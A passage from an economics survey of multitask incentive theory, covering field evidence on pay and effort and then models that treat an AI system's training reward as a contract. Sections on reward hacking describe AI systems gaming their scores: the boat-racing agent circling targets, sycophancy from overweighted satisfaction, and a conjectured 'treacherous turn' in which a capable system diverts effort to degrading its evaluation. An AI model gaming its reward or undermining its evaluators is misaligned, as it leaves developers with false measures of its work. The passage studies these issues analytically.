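A different reply keeps the original formula. Daniel Ackerberg and Maristella Botticini argued in 2002 that agents choose their work according to how well they tolerate risk. With B′ = C″ = 1, the formula gives these shares of the harvest to two kinds of farmer on two kinds of crop:

| | Safe crop, σ² = 1 | Risky crop, σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious farmer, r = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
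| Bold farmer, r = 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Each farmer would keep a smaller share of the riskier crop. But if cautious farmers grow the safe crop and keep 0.50 of it, while bold farmers grow the risky crop and keep 0.63, a researcher who can't observe r will conclude that risk strengthens incentives. Ackerberg and Botticini used wealth as a sign of how well a farmer could bear risk. Once they allowed for matching, wealthier farmers were more likely to rent at a fixed price, as the theory predicts. This supports the claim that r matters, but doesn't directly test the effect of σ².

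Researchers may also measure risk badly. Prendergast thinks this is less of a problem for executives and franchisees, whose contracts are on record, than for employees whose incentives are partly implicit. Random error in measuring risk would usually bias the estimated relationship towards zero. This could explain many of the seven studies that found no significant relationship, but not easily the nine that found a significant one in the opposite direction to the model's prediction.

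A more basic problem is that the studies don't measure the σ² in the formula, which is measurement error alone. They use the volatility of a firm's returns or a crop's yield, which includes changes in circumstances that a well-informed agent can respond to. Such changes may make effort more valuable as well as harder to judge. A companion paper, *Uncertainty and incentives* (Prendergast, 2002), considers jobs where pay depends on a supervisor's appraisal. Supervisors sometimes let their feelings about a subordinate bias the appraisal, which is another reason a negative relationship may not appear.

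Laboratory experiments avoid several of these difficulties because the experimenter controls the noise. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González had principals set pay for agents in an artificial workplace. When output depended less predictably on effort, principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. But the agents then produced substantially more, despite the weaker incentives. This contradicts the model's account of how agents respond to risk, in which a lower α reduces effort and noise affects effort only through α. The experiment supports the model only in how principals respond.

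### Doctors and teachers

A change in how Quebec paid specialist doctors gives more direct evidence on how people divide their effort. In September 1999, the provincial government offered these doctors an alternative to fee-for-service pay. Under the new mixed system, a doctor received a fixed daily amount plus a reduced fee for each service, which averaged 41% of the old fee. The daily amount covered time with patients as well as teaching and administration, which had earned nothing under fee-for-service.

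*Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives* (Dumont, Fortin and colleagues, 2008) comb, billing records with an annual survey of doctors' hours from 1996 to 2000. By 2000, about 31% of specialists were receiving at least part of their pay under the new system. The paper compares the work of doctors who switched, before and after the change, with the work of doctors who stayed on fees, so permanent differences between doctors, such as working more slowly, don't affect the result.

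| Outcome | Average change for doctors who switched |
|---|---|
| Volume of billable services | −6.15% |
| Hours spent seeing patients | −2.57% |
| Hours of teaching and administration | +7.9% |

All three changes are in the direction that the multitask model suggests. Dumont and colleagues also report that doctors spent 3.58% longer on each service, which they take as a possible sign of better care. In the published abstract, they give 3.81%. The difference is probably due to arithmetic, since subtracting the fall in hours from the fall in services gives 3.58, while dividing the remaining hours by the remaining services gives an increase of 3.81%. Both figures come from the first two rows, so neither is a separate observation of quality. Longer appointments may be better, but the data don't include patients' health.

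The responses look small beside a 59% average cut in fees, partly because the cut didn't apply to all of a doctor's work. Doctors still earned full fees in private clinics and for hospital work outside weekday hours, and they could claim at most 28 half-days in two weeks.

The reform also changed two prices at once, lowering the reward for services and introducing pay for teaching and administration. The extra teaching may be a response to the new pay alone, in which case it would not show whether clinical work and teaching compete. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because the predicted effects of such a reform are ambiguous in general, according to Dumont and colleagues.

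Selection is another problem, because a hospital department adopted the new system only if every member voted for it. A department that was already planning to teach more had a good reason to do so, and comparing each doctor with her own past doesn't remove that difference. Misreported hours are less of a concern, since the survey came from the doctors' professional body, which has no part in paying them.

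An experiment can avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who gets the new pay. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reviews two experiments with teachers, one in Kenya by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) and one in India by Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2013). In both, performance pay improved students' results on the rewarded measures without harming their results on the others.

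These results somewhat weaken the case against test-based pay. But an experiment can detect harm only in the outcomes it measures, and opponents worried most about the outcomes that are hardest to measure.

### A bonus for quantity in five factories

Researchers who want to see whether agents neglect an unmeasured task have to measure that task without the agents' knowledge. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain and colleagues hired inspectors to secretly check the quality of each worker's output in Chinese factories. Their 2015 working paper describes nine sessions at five firms in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012, with 126 workers and 2,272 hourly observations. The workers packaged or assembled parts for clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Their employers normally inspected at most 5% of the output and didn't record who had made a faulty item.

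Sessions usually lasted three days. After a baseline day, a random half of the workers could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received only a letter encouraging them to work hard. The groups then swapped. The target was on average 24% above normal output, and the bonus was roughly 40% of base pay.

| Workers | Output, bonus against letter | Defect rate, bonus against letter |
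|---|---|---|
| All | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Normally on an hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Normally on piece rates | +3.7% | No significant change |

The letter is a useful control because it raised output by about 9% over the baseline without a significant rise in the defect rate in the main regression. Workers could therefore produce more without lowering quality, but quality fell when they were paid for quantity.

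The percentage rise in defects needs careful interpretation because about a quarter of the hourly observations had no defects. The researchers added a tiny constant to every rate before taking logarithms, so a change from no defects to one counts as a huge proportional increase. They report that the results hold for other constants and for the raw rate. The simple average defect rate was 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a rise of a third (p = 0.06).

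The bonus may still have been worthwhile. If each unit can have only one defect, a group that made 1,000 units with 12 defects would make about 1,160 units with 19 defects under the bonus. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, a defect would have to cost the firm more than 20 times the value of a unit to cancel the gain. Hong and colleagues also find that output net of defects rose. The experiment confirms that agents shift effort, but a fixed wage is the best response only if the neglected task is valuable enough.

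The difference between the two groups of workers is weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues explain it by assuming that marginal cost rises ever more steeply, so workers already on piece rates have less room to speed up. With the quadratic costs of the earlier examples, both groups would respond equally. The researchers also didn't assign base pay at random, and the tasks differed between factories. Since piece-rate workers barely increased their output, they had little reason to neglect quality.

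### When the principal can see quality

Many other studies find little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think the observability of quality explains much of this. In Edward Lazear's study of windshield installers, workers on piece rates had to redo faulty work at their own cost. Hossain and List tested quantity bonuses in one of the same Chinese factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no trade-off between quantity and quality.

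Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor found that paying academic referees to meet a deadline made them faster. The payment didn't affect the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, but it slightly shortened their anonymous reports to authors. An agent may keep up its work on an unpaid task because someone who can affect its future sees the result. The one-period model leaves out this motive, but a principal can use it by observing work that she can't write into a contract.

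### Fairness and reciprocity

Agents may also put effort into an unpaid task in return for fair treatment. Fairness is a rival explanation to the multitask model for the results of a 2004 laboratory study by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt.

Some field experiments also suggest that workers reciprocate generous pay. Hong and colleagues cite one in which a higher flat wage made data entry more accurate but no faster, and another in which workers responded to a generous piece rate by improving quality, even though they weren't paid for it. The second result is the opposite of what the model predicts for competing tasks. But some of these experiments used temporary or irregular workers, who may not behave like permanent staff.

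### What each design can test

| Design | Effort shifting | Muted pay | Risk trade-off | Task grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract records | Effort not observed | Consistent, with rival explanations | Mostly unfavourable; sorting and delegation confound it | Little direct evidence |
| Pay reforms | Modest support from Quebec | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Field experiments | Support where quality is hidden | Not tested, since researchers set the pay | Not tested | Not tested |
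| Laboratory | Fairness is a rival explanation | Fairness is a rival explanation | Supported for principals, not for agents | Not tested |

The model's best-supported prediction is that agents shift effort away from a hidden task. This is also the prediction that depends least on risk, and Hong and colleagues derive it from a model with no noise. The evidence for the role of risk aversion (r) and noise variance (σ²) is much weaker.

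The model's predictions about job design have the least evidence. The sales-force and franchising studies concern who employs the agent or owns the outlet, and none of the experiments moved a task from one person to another. A direct test would take a job with one well-measured task and one badly measured task, split the tasks between different people in randomly chosen workplaces, and let managers reset pay in every workplace in the study.

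## Models that treat an AI's training reward as its contract

Holmström and Milgrom wrote about people who work for pay. AI systems receive no wage, but developers train many of them with rewards, and since 2018 several papers have treated those rewards as a contract. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviour, receives a score called a reward, and changes to score higher. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. A developer writes it by hand or fits it to people's judgements, hoping that a high-scoring system will also do what the developer wants.

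In these models, the developer is the principal, the trained system is the agent, and the reward function replaces the pay rule. Effort is any limited resource, such as computation, that the system can divide among the parts of a job. A chatbot that uses most of a fixed amount of computation on a long, well-formatted answer has less left for checking facts.

### The reward function as an incomplete contract

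*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People rarely write such contracts because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. Reward designers similarly overlook circumstances, leave out what would take too much engineering, and can't implement rewards that no known technique can teach. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

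The paper applies the 1991 model directly. A robot built to fetch coffee has a second task that its developer doesn't think of, which is to avoid hurting people in the break room. The developer of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for making room for other drivers is hard. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suggest rewarding speed less than the developer could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can still have an effect. They add that leaving an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether may sometimes be best.

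The advice to weaken rewards for the measured task relied on people doing some of the unmeasured task without being paid for it. An AI system starts with no such inclination. Lowering a self-driving car's reward for speed won't make it cooperate more if it has no reward for cooperation and no habit of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people bring their own utility functions to a job, while the designer sets an AI system's goal. They still treat the system as a strategic party because, once training has begun, it acts on the stated reward even where that differs from what the designer values.

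They also consider the rental arrangement, in which the agent keeps everything it produces. The AI counterpart would be a system whose reward is the designer's true objective, which the designer can't write down. They suggest that, as a partial substitute, a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also receive rewards based on advertising revenue or bad publicity.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their own proposal on contract law. Suppose a worker is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in the way. She walks around it, although her contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom have added an implied term to the contract. A robot with the same reward per box knocks the vase over. They conjecture that a robust solution will require systems that can predict which actions a community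 would punish and assign negative value to those actions. In the multitask model, this would amount to rewarding the tasks the designer forgot.

### Attributes that the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm can result when a robot's reward omits some of what its designer cares about. The model world has L attributes, and the designer wants all of them to be as high as possible. The robot's reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world until it has maximized its reward.

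If the state of the world converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the reward would not yet be at its maximum. Agents with interchangeable hours likewise moved them to the task that paid more. But the home contractor could at worst give no attention to care, whereas this robot can use up things that were in good condition when it started.

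Reaching the floor may do little harm, but the main theorem gives a condition under which the harm has no limit. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state either impossible or worse than u. This condition is both necessary and sufficient for the following result, which covers every u, every increasing reward that omits an attribute, and every attribute it omits. If the floor for the omitted attribute is low enough, fully optimising the reward leaves utility at u or less.

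For example, suppose two attributes satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2, utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), and the robot's reward is s₁ alone. Starting from (0, 2), where utility is −1.14, the robot first raises utility to −0.74 at (1, 1), but it then keeps raising s₁ and lowering s₂ until s₂ reaches its minimum. If that minimum is 0, the robot stops at (2, 0), where utility is again −1.14. Final utility is −2.77 if the minimum is −1, and −20.1 if it is −3.

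The result depends on diminishing returns. If utility were 2s₁ + s₂, every unit moved from s₂ to s₁ would raise utility, and the incomplete reward would do no harm. An attribute's sensitivity is its marginal utility divided by the resources that one more unit uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result holds if sensitivity falls towards zero without ever increasing as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are both sums over attributes and each further unit uses more than some minimum amount of resources.

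The paper's own example has a milder outcome than its theorem describes. A recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The reward covers only the first two. If the attributes start at (1, 1, 7, 7), utility rises from 16 to 20, then falls to 14.1 as the two omitted attributes drop to zero. If they start at (3, 3, 3, 3), utility rises from 12 to 14.1, so users end up better off. The paper presents this example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Under a limit on squares, lowering an attribute below zero uses up resources, so the robot has no reason to do it and the loss stays bounded.

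Incentive strength plays no part in this model. Dividing the reward by a hundred changes nothing, because the robot still takes it to its maximum, so a developer can't protect the omitted attributes by paying less for the others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two other remedies:

- *Limiting side effects.* If the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, a suitable reward rises only when utility does.
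- *Revising the reward.* At regular intervals, the designer rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment. Utility is then sure to rise for a while, provided that the robot works slowly enough and lowers an omitted attribute only in order to raise a rewarded one.

The process converges to the best possible state if the designer uses both remedies and the reward at each step covers the most and the least sensitive attributes. Both remedies are hard to apply, because a designer who can't list every attribute will struggle to tell a robot to leave the rest alone, and choosing the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the sensitivity of all of them.

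Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reintroduce something like incentive strength. Their agent trades the reward off against a penalty for departing from a harmless default behaviour. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They prove that, however tight the limit on how much information a reward can carry about the designer's wishes, some reward within that limit beats the default when pursued with limited pressure. This requires only that some of the default behaviours can turn out better than others. The result resembles the 1991 case for weak incentives, but it shows only that a suitable reward and pressure exist, not how a developer could find them.

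The same paper argues that a reward safe enough for a highly capable agent to pursue without limit would need a prohibitive amount of information. Its lower bound on that information is 1/p, where p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, multiplied by a number that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a million, the safety threshold is 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary reward is worth about 0.01, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach enormous figures by assuming that a single outcome takes terabytes to describe. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other.

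### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, stay closest to the 1991 model. Reward hacking is an AI system's scoring well on its evaluation without doing what its developers meant to measure. The paper claims that this is an unavoidable result of five axioms and not a fault that engineers can fix:

- The quality of an output has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
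- The evaluation reduces them to a signal with K dimensions, where K is less than N.
- The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
- Total effort is finite.
- With T tools that the system can combine, there are at least T + aT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where a is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact.

Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns, and the principal values the total at the sum of wᵢgᵢ(eᵢ). The agent maximises a similar sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

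w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation scores dimension i,

w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ if it does not.

Here rᵢ is the positive weight of dimension i in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the reward drives the system's behaviour. The rest of its behaviour follows the principal's objective. This part plays the same role as the agent's willingness, in the 1991 model, to make some effort for a fixed wage.

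By Proposition 1, the agent puts less than the ideal effort into every unscored dimension, which leaves the principal worse off. The proof uses the ratio w̃ᵢ/wᵢ, which is 1 − λ for unscored dimensions and higher for scored ones. The agent equalises w̃ᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ) across dimensions, while the ideal allocation equalises wᵢgᵢ′(eᵢ). Suppose that some unscored dimension received at least its ideal effort. Its marginal return would then be no higher than in the ideal allocation. To equalise the weighted returns, the agent would have to put at least the ideal effort into every other unscored dimension and more than the ideal into every scored one. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

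The argument is sound if every dimension receives some effort. Wang and Huang also state the result for cases where some dimensions receive none, but it can fail in those cases. For example, if the ideal allocation already puts all effort into one scored dimension, the agent may choose that same allocation.

#### One score for everything

The more serious gap is between the axioms and the effective weights. Suppose the evaluation gives each output a single score, equal to the principal's true objective. Then K = 1 and the finite-evaluation axiom holds, yet an agent that maximises this score does exactly what the principal wants, whatever λ is. The axiom allows any way of reducing N dimensions to K, but the formula for w̃ᵢ covers only evaluations that score some dimensions separately and ignore the others. The conclusion follows from that further assumption, not from finite evaluation.

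Wang and Huang object that a single overall score compresses all the dimensions into one number, so the agent can optimise in only one direction and the others go uncontrolled. But the principal's objective is also one number, and if the score points in the same direction, the compression does no harm. Distortion depends on the score's congruence with the principal's objective, which can't be determined by counting dimensions. An evaluation that scores all N dimensions also distorts effort if its weights aren't proportional to the true weights.

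Their practical claim may still be right, because nobody knows how to build a score that equals the true objective for a complicated job. But that claim is about how hard measurement is, and the axioms don't prove it.

#### The distortion index

The 1991 model predicts that an agent will neglect whatever the principal can't measure. To predict the size of this neglect before a system is deployed, Wang and Huang use the ratio Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ as a distortion index. They make two claims about the index that don't hold in general. The first is that, when returns to effort are the same in every dimension, a dimension with a higher index receives more effort. The second is that a scored dimension with an index above 1 receives more than its ideal effort.

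The proof of the ranking assumes that the true weights are equal. When they differ, a dimension with a lower index can receive more effort. Let returns be 2√e, so that effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight, and let λ = 0.5. A scored dimension with w = 1 and r = 2 has an index of 1.5. An unscored one with w = 4 has an index of 0.5 but receives 64% of the effort, because it matters much more to the principal. The index still correctly ranks effort relative to the ideal, since the first dimension receives about six times its ideal effort and the second about two thirds.

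The claim about indices above 1 fails even with equal weights. With the same returns and λ, let all three dimensions have w = 1:

| Dimension | Reward weight r | Index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 94.5% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4.6% | 33.3% |
| 3 | Unscored | 0.5 | 0.9% | 33.3% |

The second dimension has an index above 1 but receives less than a seventh of its ideal share, because nearly all the effort goes to the first. The correct threshold is the marginal value of the agent's budget under the effective weights divided by its marginal value under the true weights. In this example it is 2.97. The threshold always lies between the lowest and highest index, so only the dimension with the highest index is certain to receive too much effort.

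This affects the paper's main application, its explanation of sycophancy (a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear). Wang and Huang attribute sycophancy to a reward that overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy. Their prediction holds if satisfaction has the highest index of all, but an index above 1 isn't enough.

They also say developers can compute the index in advance by differentiating the reward model, the network that assigns the scores. But developers would need its derivative with respect to accuracy or brevity, so they must first be able to measure those qualities in an output. The index also gives every unscored dimension the same value, 1 − λ, so developers can't use it to identify which omission to worry about most.

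#### More tools, less coverage

Proposition 2 concerns AI agents that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each new tool takes about the same effort to connect, but evaluators should test it in combination with each existing one, so the work of evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of quality dimensions it covers falls towards zero. For example, if a tenth of all pairs interact and the budget covers five dimensions per tool, coverage is at most 84% with 100 tools and 10% with 1,000.

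That much follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang go on to conclude that reward hacking becomes worse without limit, and they cite Proposition 1 for the step from less coverage to more distortion. Proposition 1 compares one system with its own ideal and contains no such result. In their model the opposite can happen. With returns of 2√e, the agent achieves a share of the ideal value equal to the cosine of the angle between the effective and the true weights. If all true weights are 1, each scored dimension has a reward weight of 3 and λ = 0.5, the shares are:

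| Dimensions scored | Share of ideal value |
|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 1% | 96% |

When the evaluation scores very little, the reward barely affects the agent, which then follows the principal's objective almost everywhere. Setting every rᵢ to zero makes the allocation ideal in this model, because the agent uses its whole effort budget in any case and a reward can only move effort around. Wang and Huang exclude that case by assuming that every rᵢ is positive. Zero reward is like the home contractor's fixed wage, and it also depends on the agent already doing what the principal asks. A developer can't rely on this, because training has to create that inclination, and the model takes λ as given. Tools might also raise λ, in which case the paper's warning could be right for a reason that its proof leaves out.

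According to a further corollary, better coverage and a lower λ reinforce each other, so reducing λ is worth most where coverage is poor. The paper gives an intuition for this but no proof. In the example, halving λ to 0.25 recovers 14% of the ideal value when a tenth of the dimensions are scored, but only 3.5% when a hundredth are.

#### What they leave as conjecture

Wang and Huang separate these results from two conjectures about systems that can weaken their own evaluation, for example by producing work too complicated for the evaluator to judge. They conjecture that a system puts all its resources into its work until it reaches some level of capability, and above that level diverts some of them to degrading the evaluation. Within a certain range, a more capable system would then leave the principal worse off. They argue that extra work brings diminishing returns while the gains from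 manipulation grow, so the two must cross. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the net benefit of manipulation rises steadily, and if it doesn't, the two could cross more than once. The paper's claim to give the first economic account of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates only while it is weak, rests on these conjectures and not on the propositions.

### Choosing a reward with the response in mind

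Wang and Huang call their outcome an equilibrium, but in their model only the agent makes a choice, and the reward weights are taken as given. In the 1991 model, the principal works out how the agent will respond to each contract and then picks the best one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) restore that step in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, which describes language model training as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it.

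The leader knows the user's utility u(y) for every possible response y and chooses a reward r(y). The language model then maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a base model. Developers commonly include this penalty to keep the output fluent. The solution is that each response has a probability proportional to

(probability under the base model) × e^(r(y)/β).

Suppose that a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one otherwise, and that the user's utility is 1 for the left-leaning response and 2 for the neutral one. With β = 1 and these utilities as rewards, the neutral response appears 23% of the time and the user's average utility is 1.23. If the leader instead exaggerates the user's preference by setting the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral response appears 69% of the time and average utility rises to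 1.69.

Without a limit, the leader would exaggerate forever, so Wang and colleagues cap the reward. They prove that the best capped reward has only two levels, apart from ties. Responses that the user values above a threshold receive the maximum, and the rest receive zero. Raising the reward for one response slightly makes it more likely and all the others less likely, which increases average utility exactly when its utility is above the average. The threshold is therefore the average utility that the finished system delivers, which is 1.69 in the example.

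They tested a smoothed version on two open-weight language models and two collections of prompts, using methods that steer a model's output as it is generated. In every comparison, average reward was 0.10 to 0.32 points higher than with the same method and the unshaped reward. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rated the new responses as better or equally good in about 67% of pairs. Both figures somewhat overstate the benefit. The reward model that supplied u(y) also produced the average scores, and the GPT-4 figure counts ties in the method's favour, so a method that changed nothing could exceed 50%.

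Wang and colleagues recommend a stronger reward where Holmström and Milgrom usually recommend a weaker one. One reason is that their leader has a complete measure of what the user wants, so there is no unmeasured task to protect. The other is that their leader ignores the penalty for leaving the base model, whereas the principal in the 1991 model has to compensate the agent for its effort and so takes that effort into account. If the leader counted the penalty in full, the true utilities would be the best possible rewards, because the language model would then maximise exactly what the leader wants. In the example, the true utilities would yield 1.16 after the penalty, and the exaggerated rewards 0.69. Whether to exaggerate thus depends on why the penalty is there. If closeness to the base model protects qualities that the reward omits, such as fluency or good sense, the penalty represents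 a real loss, and the cap limits that loss only roughly.

### Several copies of one model

A developer can also run many copies of one language model and combine their answers, which raises a question similar to that of job design. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) model a designer who can give each copy its own reward and compute budget. The rewards depend on features coarser than the outputs themselves. For example, a prompt can name a broad field but not the exact balance of topics in a reading list. A larger budget produces more output but doesn't widen the range of mixes the designer can obtain, much as a higher commission made the salesperson work harder without changing how she divided her time.

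Combining copies can widen that range. The designer might have one copy pursue each topic, then merge the two lists into a mix that no single reward would have produced. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining copies helps only if it produces an output that no single copy could make, covers more kinds of content than each copy does, or escapes a constraint that binds the individual copies. Holmström and Milgrom had a different reason for dividing up tasks. Dividing them lets the principal reward easily measured work strongly without drawing effort away from work that is hard to measure.

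### What remains of the 1991 model

The table compares three of these models with the original. "Omitted attributes" is the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, "Effective weights" that of Wang and Huang, and "Reward shaping" that of Wang and colleagues.

| Feature of the 1991 model | Omitted attributes | Effective weights | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks have no measure | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
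| Effort has a rising cost | Replaced by limited resources | Replaced by a fixed budget | Replaced by the KL penalty |
| The agent does some work without incentives | Dropped | Kept | Kept, as the base model's output |
| Stronger incentives change behaviour more | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| The principal chooses the contract | Kept, with revisions over time | Dropped | Kept |
| The agent can refuse the contract | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
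| Noisy measures and a risk premium | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Ownership and job design | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

A trained system can't reject its reward function, and a reward is only a number, so a high reward costs the developer nothing. In these models, the only reason to keep a reward small is the behaviour a larger one would produce.

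## What risk aversion means when the agent is an AI

In the 1991 model, risk aversion doesn't affect how hard the agent works once it has accepted the contract. The risk premium, ½rαᵀΣα, doesn't depend on effort, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's condition for effort, αᵢ = Cᵢ, doesn't contain r, the coefficient of risk aversion. Two agents with the same costs and incentive rates therefore do the same work, even if one is more risk-averse.

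The coefficient of risk aversion, r, matters only because the agent can refuse the contract. The participation constraint makes the principal cover the agent's risk premium through the fixed payment, so she keeps the incentive rate α low to reduce that premium.

A trained system has no such choice and receives no pay, so its developer has no premium to cover. The best rates then depend only on the value of the work and on what the system's effort costs her, for instance in computation. If C is that cost, the formula for a job with one unmeasured task becomes

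α₁ = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

This is the same rate as for a risk-neutral agent. In the teaching example with k = 0.5 and both tasks worth 1 per unit, that rate is 0.50 at any level of noise, while the best rate for a risk-averse teacher falls below 0.01 at rσ² = 100. If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per unit, both rates are zero.

This is derived from the model, but Holmström and Milgrom did not publish it, and it assumes that effort doesn't affect the noise. It implies that a noisy measure is no reason to weaken a trained system's reward, except that noise may slow training. The other reason for weak incentives still applies, because a reward that draws effort away from unmeasured work does as much harm with a trained system as with a person.

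### The KL penalty as a cost of effort

In many training methods, the closest thing to an effort cost is the KL penalty for departing from a reference model. For normal distributions, this penalty has the same form as the quadratic cost in the earlier examples.

Suppose that the measured quality of the reference model's answers has a normal distribution with variance s². If training raises the mean by t and leaves the variance alone, the KL divergence is t²/(2s²). With a penalty weight of κ, the cost is

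C(t) = κt²/(2s²),

and a reward of α per unit of quality gives t = αs²/κ. A heavier penalty makes the system respond less to the reward, as a larger C″ did for a human agent. Assuming an unchanged variance loses nothing, because the exponential reweighting that solves such problems shifts a normal distribution without widening it.

With two qualities, the penalty also determines whether the tasks compete. If both qualities have variance 1 across the reference model's answers, with correlation ρ, a reward of α on the first alone raises it by α/κ and changes the second by ρα/κ. Each unit gained in the measured quality therefore raises the unmeasured one by half a unit if ρ = 0.5, and lowers it by half a unit if ρ = −0.5, as in the teaching example. The tasks are cost substitutes exactly when ρ is negative.

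A developer could estimate ρ before training by having people grade a sample of the reference model's answers on both qualities. The estimate would be rough at best, because real answers aren't normally distributed and the correlation may change as training moves the system away from the reference model.

### Where risk aversion comes back

The coefficient r affects a system's behaviour again if the system is risk-averse and can influence the variance of its results. Suppose it can use a safe method with an average result of 1 and no variance, or a bold one with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 4. At a reward rate of α, these are worth α and 1.5α − 2rα² to the system, so it chooses the safe method whenever rα is above 0.25. With r = 0.4, it uses the bold method at α = 0.5 and the safe one at α = 1. Doubling the reward rate from 0.5 to 1 therefore lowers the average result from 1.5 to 1,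 which is worse for a risk-neutral developer.

Effort itself may also increase the variance. If the standard deviation of the error is σt instead of σ, and the cost is t²/2, the system chooses

t = α / (1 + rσ²α²).

At rσ² = 1, the system's effort rises with the strength of the reward, α, until it peaks at 0.5 when α = 1. Strengthening the reward further reduces effort, to 0.4 at α = 2.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which corresponds to r = 0. A developer can give a system a positive r by training it to maximise the expected value of the exponential utility −e^(−rR), where R is its reward after costs. Noise that the system can't influence still doesn't change which plan is best, so this utility changes behaviour only if the system can choose between more and less risky plans.

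The party that bears the risk may also be a person or a firm. Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* (2024), treat the user of an AI system as the principal and its developer as the agent. The developer chooses high or low ethical alignment. High alignment costs more effort but makes large benefits to the user more likely. Yoo and Giannetti solve two cases:

- *The user can observe alignment.* The contract specifies the level, and a risk-averse developer gets a fixed payment that just covers the effort and the value of refusing.
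- *The user can't observe alignment, and the developer is risk-neutral.* The developer keeps all the benefits and pays the user a fixed "alignment price". This is the rental arrangement again, and it achieves the same result as full observation.

They don't derive the contract for a risk-averse developer whose alignment work the user can't observe, though they note that insurance and incentives conflict in that case. If pay is linear and the noise is normal, the one-task formula gives the contract, with r now measuring the developer's risk aversion. Their model also treats alignment as a single task, so it can't show whether paying for the visible benefits would draw the developer away from safety work that the user never sees.

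### Measured risk attitudes

Several researchers have offered language models choices between gambles and sure amounts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal chances. They offered each model sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, each amount 50 times, and estimated the amount at which the model switched from the gamble to the sure payment. Because the amounts were whole numbers, a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5 and counts as risk-neutral.

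Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. With exponential utility, the implied r is about 0.05 per token for GPT-4.1 and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. In support, they found that the earlier models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier.

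Other models responded to who would receive the tokens:

| Model | Itself | A human | Another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
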